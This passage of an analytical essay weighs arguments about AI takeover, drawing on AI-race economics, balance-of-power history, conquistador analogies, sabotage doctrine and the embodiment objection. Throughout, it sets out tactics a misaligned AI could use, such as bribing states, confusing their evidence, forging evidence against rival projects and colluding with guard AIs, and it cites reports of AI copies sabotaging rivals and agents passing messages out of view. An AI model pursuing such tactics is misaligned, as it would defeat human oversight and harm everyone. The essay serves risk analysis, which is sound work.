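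The lead therefore has to be long, and rivals have several ways to shorten it. One is to earn more, because a project that sells nothing has less to spend on computers than its competitors, and in a booming economy it would soon be poor by comparison. Kokotajlo replies that AI companies can live on investors' money for years, as DeepMind did. A company can also sell the use of its model and keep the model itself secret, but rivals can then train their own models on its answers, which is known as distillation.

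Trade also protects the rest of the world as a group. Forethought considers an economy in which AI keeps accelerating growth, so the biggest trading bloc grows fastest. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. To outgrow them instead, it would first have to produce more than half of world output, which Forethought thinks a big lead in AI might achieve, and then stop its technology from spreading. Stopping the spread would be hard because American AI would earn the most by telling workers in, say, Germany how to build robots in German factories, which would put the robots in Germany.

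This is a good objection to the idea of American dominance, but a weaker one to the idea of dominance by a misaligned AI. If copies of the same AI gave the instructions in every factory, the technology could spread to every country without giving the AI a rival.

A rival could also wipe out most of a lead at once by stealing the model's weights. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that security specialists rank AI companies' defences at level 2 or 3 on a scale of 5, and only the top level would keep out a determined and well-funded state. But if the stolen model was misaligned, the thief would be running another copy of it, and would have to remove goals that the original developers had failed to remove or even notice. Someone would have to build a different model to create a rival to the AI itself, and not just to the company that made it.

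Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also mention sabotage and attacks on data centres. They argue that an intelligence explosion might not give any country a decisive advantage, because it makes losing control of the AI more likely. That should discourage governments from racing, but it is not reassuring about an AI gaining control, since the AI might then have the advantage instead.

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for the research organisation RAND, combines copying and self-reinforcing growth in one model. It has two economic blocs, one of which gets a head start, and thousands of simulations follow the gap between them for twenty years under different assumptions. With a three-month head start, the runs divided as follows:

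- In 20% to 24% of runs, the system was stable, so the gap tended to close.
- In 34% to 38%, the gap tended to widen, but it did not reach a hundredfold difference in income within twenty years. The leader's income in runs of this sort was on average only about 30% higher.
- In 39% to 46%, the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's.

A two-year head start left the first figure almost unchanged and raised the last to about 60%. In 96% of the extreme cases, having better AI directly sped up the improvement of AI. Without that effect, and with plenty of hardware, the gap still grows if b × r is greater than c × s. Here b is how much the leader learns from putting its AI to use, r is how much better AI increases that use, c is how fast the follower catches up in technology, and s is how fast the gap in use closes by itself. In one of Sytsma's examples, b and r are both 0.9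 while c and s are both 0.2, so b × r is 0.81 and c × s is 0.04.

Sytsma had no data for several of the most important quantities and deliberately drew them from wide ranges. Different ranges would give different percentages, so these are not the chances that these things will happen. The model also assumes that AI can replace human workers perfectly and stays under its owners' control. It does show that copying does not always let others catch up, and that a few months can matter a great deal if AI improves itself. But even with self-improvement, the hundredfold gap took about ten years on average to develop, which is a long time for an AI to stay ahead of everyone trying to copy it.

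### Where the leads stand in late 2026

Going by public test scores, the top laboratories are close together. In October 2026, four companies in two countries had models within five points of one another on an index by the firm Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot launched that month, scored 55 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had 58, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon all had 53.

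Moonshot released Kimi's weights in November, making it an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured each model's lag as the time since a closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December, Kimi was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Using a different index, the research group Epoch AI found that the lag has averaged four months since January. If METR's doubling time applied to these gaps, the best closed model would be about 1.6 to 1.7 times as able as Kimi and about 2.5 times as able as Ergo. A model that is behind can still be harmful. In a test reported in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes.

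People disagree about whether the followers could keep up without the leaders' help. American companies accuse Chinese ones of relying on distillation, and they strengthened their defences against it in 2026. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) argues in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that Kimi K3.1 Pro disproves the accusation because it improved despite those defences. This is some evidence that the leaders cannot easily stop others from catching up, but it comes from only one model, released within months of the new defences.

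All these figures compare released models, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A misaligned AI might try to gain control while its developers were still testing it, so outsiders might have no way to measure its lead at the time.

Leads might also grow as AI takes over more of the research. METR studied Anthropic for 11 weeks and estimated that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), reports a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8, and results from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026. It concluded that growth in computing power could not explain the change, but the public version of its report omits the detailed evidence.

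The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, brought its predictions forward because of the estimate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

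If its rival stayed at the old speed, a company moving 1.9 times as fast would add almost eleven months of the rival's progress to its lead every year. But a rival with similar AI would speed up too, and there is no sign in the October scores that one company has left the others behind. If every company sped up, each month of lead would represent more progress, so one company could still gain a large advantage in ability even if the others were never more than a few months behind.

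### A discovery that two laboratories made separately

In December 2026 the public learned that a very small group had a capability that, as far as anyone knows, nobody else had. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had discovered flaws in part of the cryptography that internet security relies on. These flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so they had always been there. Both companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and kept their methods secret. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics, were not affected.

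Believers in premise 2 can point out that this lead was in knowledge that much of the world's security may depend on, and that it did not require an army or a large share of the economy. A misaligned AI that found such a weakness first would have no reason to tell a government, and could keep it secret while everyone else went on trusting the old cryptography. Replacing that cryptography takes time even after a warning, and the two companies expect to finish only in the first half of 2027.

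On the other hand, two laboratories made the discovery independently, as one would expect if the leaders are close together. The companies are keeping the dates secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the first was ahead by days or by months. The advantage will also disappear wherever people adopt the new standards. An AI relying on it would have to turn it into something more lasting before then, without revealing the weakness.

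### Why the American nuclear monopoly did not bring control

From 1945 to 1949, the United States had a much longer lead in atomic weapons. It also had the world's largest economy and a victorious army. Yet in 1946 the Soviet Union refused an American plan for international control of atomic energy, and in 1948 it blockaded West Berlin.

Part of the explanation is that the lead was in a single weapon, which could destroy cities but could not be used to govern them. The United States had only a handful of bombs at first. It had no long-range missiles, so its bombers would have had to get past Soviet air defences. The lead also did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own bomb, which it tested in August 1949. Soviet spies had been inside the American project since the war, and Kokotajlo rightly uses this case to argue that a project can stay years ahead even if it leaks badly. But the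 United States could have used its four-year lead to dominate the world only if it was prepared to start another world war.

The United States was not prepared to use its lead to try to take control of the world. A participant in the reading group suggested that a country would decline a gamble with a 50% chance of ruling the world and a 50% chance of destruction, while an AI with unlimited aims might accept it. If so, an AI might at least be tempted to try with a lead that was not decisive for the United States.

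In other respects the AI would be worse off. Katja Grace pointed out that the United States was already a large part of the world, and that a small group within the bomb project could hardly have used the bomb to take over. The physicists at Los Alamos knew how to build a weapon that no other country had, but they could not order anyone to drop it. An AI with a similar lead in knowledge would be in the same position until it had people or machines to act for it. Its best chance of doing better than the Americans would be to keep improving rapidly, because its rivals would then have to catch up with something new every month, whereas the Soviet Union only had to reproduce one device.

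## Whether independent powers would unite against it

A coup in one country can succeed by seizing a palace, a broadcaster and a few barracks, because officials elsewhere in the country are used to obeying whoever holds them. The world as a whole has no equivalent seat of power. An AI that controlled the American government would still face China, Russia, India and the other nuclear powers, along with thousands of firms and movements that could refuse its orders. They agree on very little, but almost all of them would lose by being ruled, so they have a reason to help stop a would-be ruler. Together they would have most of the world's soldiers and factories, and probably most of its AI. Premise 3 is that they would not act together in time.

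Balance-of-power theory predicts that they would. In its best-known version, Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979), states have no government above them, so each must secure its own survival. When one state grows strong enough to threaten the rest, they build up their own strength or form alliances. They prefer to join the weaker of two coalitions, because they want power mainly for security and the stronger coalition threatens them more. Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, quotes Waltz's remark that in international politics "success leads to failure". The standard example is modern Europe, where coalitions stopped Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler. If the theory applied to an AI, more powers would oppose it as it grew stronger.

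### How often balancing has worked

Balance-of-power theory grew out of European history, so it needs testing elsewhere. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) collects eight studies of other state systems, including those of ancient Assyria, India, China and Rome, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. In many of these systems, one state came to dominate. An article from the same project, *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007), rejects the claim that balancing reliably prevents such dominance. In *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, Nexon (2009) thought that at best a weak version of the theory could be saved.

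Kaufman and colleagues give several reasons why balancing fails. Stopping a would-be ruler benefits every state, including those that do nothing, so each is tempted to leave the fighting to others. Some states join the stronger side for a share of the winnings, which Schweller calls bandwagoning for profit. States often can't tell who the real threat is, and an alliance against the current leader may clear the way for the next one. A state could also save itself by copying the leader's army or tax system, but such reforms threaten powerful people at home, who resist them.

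The most complete failure of balancing happened in China. Seven large states had fought one another there for over two centuries before one of them, Qin, conquered the other six between 230 and 221 BC. Hui (2004), in *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics*, argues that a state can overcome the usual obstacles to domination by dividing its enemies, using ruthless tactics and strengthening itself through reforms. Early Chinese histories record that Qin bribed a minister in Zhao to accuse Zhao's best general of treason, and that the king had the general killed. Qi's chief minister also took Qin's money, and Qi stayed out of the war until it was the only rival left. Hui concludes that domination by one state is no less possible than a balance of power.

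An AI could benefit from the same weaknesses, especially confusion about who the threat is. It would probably act through a company or a government, so other states might mistake its actions for an American or Chinese bid for power and arm themselves against that country, perhaps with the AI's help. A strong state's neighbours usually resist it first because they would be its next targets, but an AI on the internet has no neighbours, so geography would not determine who should act first.

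Other powers might not see the AI as a conqueror. Levy and Thompson (2010) studied alliances over the past five centuries in *Balancing on Land and at Sea* and found that European states often united against the strongest power on the continent, but much less often against the leading sea power. When power at sea was more concentrated, the coalitions against the leader were fewer and smaller, and states allied with it more often than against it. Levy and Thompson argue that this is because sea powers care more about access to markets than about taking other great powers' land. An AI that sold cheap research and software to everyone would look more like a trading sea power such as Victorian Britain than a land conqueror such as Napoleon.

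These studies fall well short of showing that one AI could rule everyone. Kaufman and colleagues count a system as dominated once one state controls most of it, so Rome qualifies even though the neighbouring Parthian empire stayed independent. No state has ever controlled the whole world. Qin's dynasty collapsed in rebellions about fifteen years after its victory. The ancient states that hesitated had no nuclear weapons, which now let a fairly weak country threaten a very strong one, and modern nationalism makes foreign rule harder to impose. But Europe's balance survived partly because Russia and the United States came in from the edges to oppose the strongest power at the centre, and the world as a whole has no outside powers to do the same.

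### Conquerors who found allies

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) uses three conquests of the early 1500s to argue that an AI would not need to be stronger than everyone else combined to take over.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people. Cortés won over towns that resented Aztec rule, entered the capital, Tenochtitlan, as a guest, and took the emperor hostage. In 1520 the city rose up and drove out the Spaniards, who suffered heavy losses. They came back the next year with 80,000 to 200,000 native allies and captured the city.

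Francisco Pizarro reached the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He kidnapped its emperor at a supposedly peaceful meeting, gave orders through him for months, and later ruled through a puppet.

Afonso de Albuquerque set out to control Indian Ocean trade by seizing its main ports, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers. His opponents sometimes had more cannons than he did. His attack on Aden failed in 1513 and the trade route through the Red Sea stayed open, so Kokotajlo is too generous in considering the plan complete by that year.

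In Kokotajlo's view, better ships, armour and guns explain only part of the Spanish and Portuguese conquests. The conquerors were also better at diplomacy, because Spain and Portugal had spent decades taking islands and ports while their victims had never met such visitors. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes conquest as a process of getting people to obey you, in which each victory brings allies for the next battle. One participant in the discussion of that talk compared it to getting rich, saying that the richest people are not a million times cleverer than average, but are good enough to stay on top of a business that grows to serve the whole world. If conquest works like that, the size of an empire depends less on the conqueror's advantage than on how much there is to conquer, so the size of the world would offer little protection.

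Historians would correct the popular version of these stories in three ways. First, only about one in a hundred of the attackers at the last siege of Tenochtitlan was Spanish. The peoples of Mexico were rivals looking for help against one another, and many of them wanted help against the Aztecs, the strongest power they knew. They were balancing against the Aztecs, and this brought the Spaniards to power.

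Disease mattered too, though people disagree about how much. Smallpox killed huge numbers in Mexico, and the Incas were suffering from a plague and a civil war when Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo replies that smallpox reached Tenochtitlan only after Cortés had already held its emperor hostage and been driven out, that it also struck his allies, and that it played no part in Afonso's success. Kokotajlo once limited the argument to "times of chaos & disruption", but dropped the limit after reading three histories of the period. Kokotajlo should have kept it for Mexico and Peru, because the defeat of an empire during an epidemic is weak evidence that a stable one would fall the same way.

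Gaining real control also took much longer than winning the famous battles. At first the Spaniards kept local rulers in place and used the existing tribute systems. In Peru, their puppet ruler, Manco Inca, escaped and destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements. The Spaniards did not complete their conquest until 1572, forty years after Pizarro's arrival.

The East India Company shows that a conqueror need not be a state. The company's directors were in London, months away from India by ship. In 1757 it defeated the ruler of Bengal at the battle of Plassey, largely because the commander of his army, Mir Jafar, had made a secret deal with the company and held back his troops. The company later gained the right to collect Bengal's taxes and used the money to pay Indian soldiers, who conquered much of the rest of India for it.

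The use of local allies carries over best to AI. Kokotajlo suggests that a takeover might look more like a war between two groups of humans than like humans fighting robots. The group with AI advisers would win, and the advisers would end up in charge. A leader losing a civil war, or a country afraid of its neighbour, might accept help from an AI without asking many questions, much as the Aztecs' enemies accepted help from Cortés.

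The conquerors' advantage in experience carries over less well to an AI. No AI has taken over a world before, and an AI's opponents can read about Cortés just as it can. People have been warning about an AI takeover for decades, whereas nobody had warned the Incas about Pizarro. Warning can make a large difference. Japan in the 1850s was far behind the Western powers in weapons, but it had seen what they had done to China and modernised fast enough to stay independent.

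An AI's potential allies would also have good reason to doubt its promises. The Spaniards broke their treaties with the peoples who had helped them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes a "power shift" problem, in which a country's promises are hard to believe when it is about to become much stronger, because whatever makes it keep them now may not matter afterward. The paper is about the United States, but an AI asking for help to gain control would have the same problem. This should make allies harder to find, though perhaps not by much. The Tlaxcalans, who had fought beside Cortés, got better treatment than other native peoples after the conquest, so a power that expected the AI to win might join it early even if it trusted none of its promises.

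Beyond a certain size, conquest may also stop making further conquest easier. Another participant in the discussion of Kokotajlo's talk estimated that large premodern empires seldom grew beyond about 60 million people, and that the Mongol empire, which reached about 110 million, soon split in a war of succession. Distance made it hard to send orders, and conquered peoples had less and less in common with their rulers. An AI whose copies shared its goals could send orders in seconds and would have no heirs to fight over succession, so these limits would probably not apply to it.

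### Ten powers against one AI

Even powers that all want to stop an AI may fail to do it. Suppose there are ten of them, and resistance works if at least six join. If each joins with probability 0.7, independently of the others, six or more will join about 85% of the time. If each becomes somewhat less sure, and the probability falls to 0.5, six or more will join only about 38% of the time.

An AI could lower its opponents' chances by making each power less likely to join, by buying some of them off, or by staying hidden until it was so strong that more of them were needed to stop it. People could raise those chances in the opposite ways. The table gives examples calculated in the same way.

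| What happens | How many must join | Chance that each one joins | Chance that resistance works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 6 of 10 | 0.7 | 85% |
| False information makes the powers doubt the threat | 6 of 10 | 0.5 | 38% |
| The AI bribes two powers to stay out | 6 of the other 8 | 0.7 | 55% |
| The powers notice late | 8 of 10 | 0.7 | 38% |
| Two take bribes and the rest notice late | all of the other 8 | 0.7 | 6% |
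| An open attack alarms everyone | 6 of 10 | 0.9 | over 99% |
| The powers have doubts but get an early warning | 4 of 10 | 0.5 | 83% |

The AI does best by combining its methods. Resistance would still have a fair chance after two bribes or a late start, but the two together would leave it almost none. Early warning would make up for a lot of hesitation, but it isn't guaranteed. Outside researchers, for example, took about three months to notice the OpenAI agents' messages on the German wiki.

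The probability that a power joins depends on what it has to gain. A power that resists loses money and perhaps lives, and the AI may punish it if resistance fails. Its choice changes the outcome only when exactly five of the other nine join. If each of the nine joins with probability 0.7, that happens about 17% of the time. A power that thinks only of itself should therefore join only if its losses from joining would be less than 17% of what it would gain from stopping the AI. It might accept very large losses to avoid permanent subjection but only small ones to resist a small demand, which gives a patient AI a reason to ask for one small thing at a time.

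A treaty can reduce the fear of resisting alone. Many treaties come into force only when a set number of countries have ratified them. Governments could likewise agree to cut off a dangerous AI's computers and money, with the agreement binding only once at least six had signed, so the first to sign would risk little. The agreement would still need a clear trigger and a way to check that everyone had acted on it.

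The calculation leaves out that governments watch one another and often rely on the same information. Suppose that half the time the evidence is clear and each power joins with probability 0.9, while the other half it is confusing and each joins with probability 0.5. The average probability is still 0.7, but resistance works 69% of the time instead of 85%. An AI could weaken all ten powers by confusing the evidence they rely on, without having to deal with each one. The powers are also unequal. American and Chinese companies make the leading models, so if those two governments stayed out, the other eight might not be able to do much.

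### Sabotaging a dangerous project

An AI would be easier to stop if one country could do it alone. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that this is already nearly the case. They call the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that tries to gain dominance through AI endangers its rivals whether it keeps control of the AI or loses it, so they can be expected to sabotage the project, perhaps first with secret cyberattacks that spoil the model's training and eventually with strikes on data centres. The expectation of sabotage should deter any state from trying. To keep the arrangement stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to state in advance what they would respond to and how, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside.

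In the example of the ten powers, MAIM lowers the number that must act from six to one. Even if each state had only a 30% chance of attacking, there would be a 97% chance that at least one would. On this view, the world's division into rival states is a great advantage, because any of them can attack without the others' agreement.

Experts disagree widely about how likely states are to start a preventive war over AI, and Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end of the range. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed attacking the Soviet Union before it could become a nuclear rival, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, and both countries acquired nuclear weapons.

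Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, agree that a race to superintelligence would invite attack, but list three exceptions: rivals might not realise what superintelligence means, might not know about the project, or might think they can win the race themselves. Katzke and Futerman doubt that anyone could hide a project of that size. The last exception seems more important in late 2026, when Chinese models are close behind American ones. A government that close may prefer to spend its money on catching up.

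Katzke and Futerman think a better answer is an agreement not to build superintelligence, enforced by inspections, because states would prefer that everyone held back and race only if they expect others to. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could instead convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. That would make war less likely, but it would not restrain an AI that had escaped American control.

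MAIM is also less suited to stopping a misaligned AI than to deterring an ambitious government. The threat of sabotage is meant to deter people who are planning to dominate others, but the developers of a misaligned AI might have no such plan. They might see it as an ordinary product, and so might every foreign intelligence service. By the time anyone discovered that it was misaligned, its copies could be running in many countries, including the one considering an attack, in which case bombing a single data centre would achieve little. An AI could even forge evidence that a competing project was dangerous so that governments would destroy it. If the strikes then led to a war between great powers, the AI could benefit from the chaos, as Pizarro did.

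### Using other AIs as guards

If people are too slow to notice what an AI is doing, other AIs might notice. A commenter on KatjaGrace's post quoted a 2007 talk in which the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro imagined a large community of humans and AIs living under a constitution. People could not monitor machines that think faster than they do, but the machines could monitor one another, and each would have an interest in stopping any that broke the rules.

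Using one AI to guard another has become more practical now that several companies have models of similar ability. A guard that is almost as capable as the AI it watches has a fair chance of detecting its deception, and it can read far more logs than any human inspector. But competition among many developers may also make the guards less trustworthy. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* presents an economic model in which firms divide their resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, more goes into speed and less into safety, and the risk of disaster from the AI they build goes up.

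The guards might then side with the AI they were supposed to watch. Bitter rivals have often cooperated against outsiders. Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force sent to arrest him, and Pizarro's men fought a civil war among themselves, yet the Aztecs and Incas could not exploit these quarrels well enough to avoid conquest. In 1900, eight competing powers sent a joint army into China to put down the Boxer uprising. Misaligned AIs from different companies might share at least an interest in stopping people from retraining them or shutting them down. Kokotajlo expects that AIs could take over the world even while competing fiercely with one another.

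*Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* acknowledges that the analogy depends on assumptions that may be false. One is that alignment will fail, and it would have to fail in the guards as well as in the AI they watch. Even misaligned guards would have reason to be careful, because an AI that wants everything is a threat to other AIs too. Waltz's reasoning would lead the weaker ones to join people against the strongest. To side with the strongest instead, they would also have to believe its promises. Patell and Guest point out that a government's promises about the distant future are hard to trust because its intentions can change with its leaders. An AI whose weights never changed might be more predictable, but only to someone who could find out its goals.

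The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Agents betrayed one another in Anthropic's prisoner's dilemma, but the truces between Anthropic's warring copies and the OpenAI agents' wiki suggest that collusion is a real possibility. In each case, though, the agents that cooperated came from a single company and risked little by doing so. It would be more worrying if a guard built by one company regularly covered up for another company's AI, especially when reporting it would have earned a reward.

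Guards can also fail without being disloyal. Companies train their models on much of the same text, and some train them on the outputs of other models, so a deception that fools one guard may fool several. Using guards from different developers and keeping them from communicating privately should make both shared mistakes and collusion less likely. One honest guard could be enough to raise the alarm, if people believed it over the others.

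If several AIs took over together, the world would have several rulers. To rule alone, one of them would have to defeat the others or merge with them, and some of the others might want human allies against it.

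## What the objection from lack of a body says

An AI that won allies as Cortés did would still have no hands of its own, and many people stop worrying at this point. The essay *Memetic Judo #2* gives a typical example of their reasoning. Strong AI could do little in the real world unless someone put it inside robot bodies, and it would probably not turn against people while it needed them to maintain its servers and power supply. That is already two arguments, one about what the AI could do and one about what it would risk. At least five different claims go by the name of the body objection:

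- Real intelligence requires a body.
- Nothing matters to a system without a body, so it cannot have goals.
- A system without a body cannot use force.
- An AI depends on hardware that people can switch off.
- Thinking cannot replace slow physical experiments.

Whether an AI could use force depends on which weapons and robots it could command, and whether people could switch it off depends on who controls its electricity. These are factual questions that no theory of the mind can answer. The claims about intelligence, goals and experiments are more general, and AI systems have now done enough to test them.

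### Intelligence without a body

In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed the "physical grounding hypothesis", which holds that an intelligent system must get all its knowledge from physical sensors and express all its goals as physical action, so typed input and output do not count. He noted that evolution took about three billion years to get from single cells to fish, whereas writing and expert knowledge appeared only in the last few thousand years. Brooks concluded from this that moving about and sensing one's surroundings is the hard part of intelligence, and that language and reasoning are fairly simple once a creature can do that.

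The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in 2007 that people also need their bodies to notice what is relevant. Someone betting on a horse usually looks at its age, jockey and past races, but the result sometimes depends on the horse's allergy to goldenrod or a quarrel between the jockey and the owner. People recognise such facts as relevant when they come across them, although nobody could list them all in advance. Dreyfus thought people can do this because things already matter to them, given their needs, size and ways of moving. He thought a program could match this ability only if it included a model of something very like a human body, with its desires, pleasures and pains.

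These ideas are still popular. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2026), Brooks recently wrote that embodied AI is "having its moment in the sun now". But the physical grounding hypothesis has failed as a claim about what software can do. Language models learned largely from text, the kind of typed input that Brooks dismissed. By late 2026, systems built on them had written a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, broken into another company's servers and found unknown weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet. Brooks's remark about which abilities are hard has held up better, since software could prove theorems long before robots could do most skilled manual work.

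A defender could weaken the hypothesis. The Foresight Institute's *Is robo habilis a gateway to intelligence* grants that a blind paraplegic is still intelligent, and argues that intelligence needs the mental mechanism for controlling a body, but not the body itself. A defender could also say that an AI agent has a body of sorts, because it acts by running code and senses by reading the results. Either version may be true, but an AI in a data centre could satisfy both, so neither is reassuring.

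Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, make a more sweeping argument, that no machine will ever have general intelligence:

1. A computer can reproduce a behaviour only if someone, or some training process, can supply an adequate mathematical model of it.
2. Human intelligence comes from a whole organism living in a natural and social environment, and nobody can fully model a system that complex.
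3. Machine learning offers a guarantee of success only if the situations a model meets later are statistically like those it trained on.
4. Human affairs do not repeat themselves in this way, so machines will fail when they meet something absent from their training material.

They call such processes non-ergodic, meaning that an average over many cases does not show what will happen in one case over time. They borrow the physicist Ole Peters's example of a gamble in which each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal probability. The average amount of money across all players grows by 5% a round. But a player who wins once and loses once goes from $100 to $90, and nearly everyone who keeps playing ends up with almost nothing.

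The prediction in step 4 has not held up well. The cryptographic weaknesses could hardly have been in any training material, because as far as anyone knows nobody had found them before. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that mathematics follows explicit rules, and that they have always accepted that machines can handle such systems. This is a fair defence, but it leaves them with the narrower claim that machines will fail in open-ended human affairs.

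That claim would matter a great deal, since a takeover has to happen among people, but the argument does not establish it. A machine with no guarantee of success may still succeed. Human brains have no guarantee either, yet Landgrebe and Smith accept that brains respond well to new situations without preparation. A machine might do so in its own way, without modelling a brain. In *Why machines do not understand*, Landgrebe and Smith (2023) compare a machine's version of the mind to a weather forecast, which emulates the weather only in part. In June 1944 a partial emulation was good enough for the Allies to choose a day for the Normandy landings.

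Landgrebe and Smith's criticism of test scores is better supported. OpenAI audited 138 problems that a strong model had not solved consistently in a popular programming test, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. It also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the answers from memory. But some of the flawed problems had tests that rejected correct solutions, which made the models look worse than they were. Landgrebe and Smith also grant that a bad measurement does not show that an ability is missing.

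Bales agrees that nobody understands general intelligence well enough to be confident about whether or when machines will have it. But as Sotala pointed out, a takeover might not require full general intelligence.

### Goals without a body

The philosopher John Haugeland complained that computers "don't give a damn". *The Prospects for AI*, a set of teaching notes from Lancaster University, explains that for Haugeland a computer has no sense of self that experience could enlarge or diminish. Someone who translates an embarrassing story into German has to understand why it is embarrassing, and Haugeland thought this understanding requires a self that can feel guilt or shame.

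Bales turns this into an objection to the claim that an AI might take over. A system has goals only if it gives a damn, and it can give a damn only if it has a body and a place in a social world. If an AI can have neither, it has no goals and will not seek power. Bales thinks this argument should shift people's views somewhat but is not decisive, because developers might one day build systems that do give a damn, and a system might pursue goals in the relevant sense without giving a damn.

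The second reason seems enough. A chess program can take your queen without wanting anything. An AI could likewise seize power without being able to feel embarrassment, as long as it chose actions because they led to some result and looked for another way when something blocked it. The copies of Claude that sabotaged one another and locked their rivals out in Anthropic's server experiment did this, though they may have had no will in Landgrebe and Smith's sense, which implies consciousness.

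Haugeland may still have a point about persistence. The copies that dropped their tasks after losing a contest did not hold those goals very firmly. Taking over the world would require an AI to pursue the same goal for months or years, through setbacks and changes of instructions. Nobody has shown that training produces goals that durable, though it is hard to see why having a body would change this.

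### Thinking and experiment

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve the world's problems. Kelly argues that a mind cannot get results by thinking if it cannot also run experiments, build prototypes and watch them fail, and that physical processes often limit the speed of progress. Kelly (2017) lists five assumptions behind the idea of an AI takeover that had no supporting evidence at the time, including the assumption that a superintelligence could solve most of our problems.

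How much this would slow an AI depends on the work. Suppose a project takes people ten years, eight of thinking and two of experiments that must be done in sequence. An AI that thinks a thousand times as fast finishes the thinking in about three days, but the experiments still take two years, so the AI completes the project only about five times as fast as people would.

Mathematical research involves almost no waiting, which helps to explain how Anthropic's agents could prove Fermat's Last Theorem so quickly. An AI looking for flaws in software can also test its ideas at once. But developing a new medicine or a new kind of factory involves waiting for physical processes. An AI could run many experiments side by side, or replace some of them with simulations, but it could not speed up a process such as the aging of mice.

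The point also applies to the conquest of the Americas. In a discussion on Understanding AI, the journalist Timothy B. Lee's newsletter, one participant noted that the Europeans brought their guns with them. If they had arrived without modern tools, they would have needed decades to make guns from scratch.

So Kelly is largely right about physical technology. A sudden lead in weapons or industry is less likely than a sudden lead in software, and rivals can catch up while the experiments run. The need for experiments would hinder an AI much less if it relied on hacking, trade or talk, because it would be using existing technology and would often learn within minutes whether an attempt had worked.

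### Force, coercion and other ways to get people to act

*The Enforcement Approach to Coercion* (Anderson, 2010) defines force as physical means of moving, manipulating, invading or constraining a human body. An AI with no body cannot use force in this sense without a machine or a person to do it. Force is also less useful to a ruler than it looks. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, distinguishes taking what you want from making someone give it to you. Brute force achieves only what requires no cooperation, such as expelling or killing people. A police officer can knock a suspect out, but to get the suspect to walk to jail, the officer uses a hold that hurts less when the suspect comes along.

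The hold is a small case of coercion. The best-known analysis of coercion comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick. In the simplified form given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, one party coerces another not to do something if and only if:

1. the coercer aims to keep the victim from doing it;
2. the coercer tells the victim that doing it will bring a consequence that makes it less attractive than not doing it;
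3. the victim finds this credible;
4. the victim does not do it; and
5. part of the victim's reason is to make the consequence less likely.

The same conditions cover coercing people into doing something, which amounts to keeping them from refusing. Nozick leaves out direct force, because someone who is dragged away has not chosen anything. None of the conditions requires the coercer to have a body.

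Payment, deception and persuasion can also work without physical contact. The table shows how a landlord might use each method to get a tenant out of a flat.

| Method | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Force | It moves or restrains the person's body | Bailiffs carry the tenant out |
| Coercion | It threatens to make the person worse off for refusing | The landlord threatens to wreck the tenant's car |
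| Payment | It offers to make the person better off for agreeing | The landlord offers $5,000 |
| Deception | It gives the person false beliefs | The landlord says that the building is about to collapse |
| Persuasion | It gives honest reasons, with no reward or penalty attached | The landlord points out a cheaper flat nearby |

Threats and payments both attach a consequence to a choice. Telling them apart requires a baseline, which is the situation the person would otherwise be in. "Your money or your life" is a threat from a robber, but might be an offer from a company selling a life-saving drug.

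The right baseline is sometimes unclear. Nozick imagines an owner who regularly beats a slave and one day proposes to skip the beating in return for a service. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with how anyone should treat another person. The philosopher David Zimmerman considers an employer who offers a pittance to someone stranded on an island, and calls the offer coercive if the employer has stopped the person from getting a boat.

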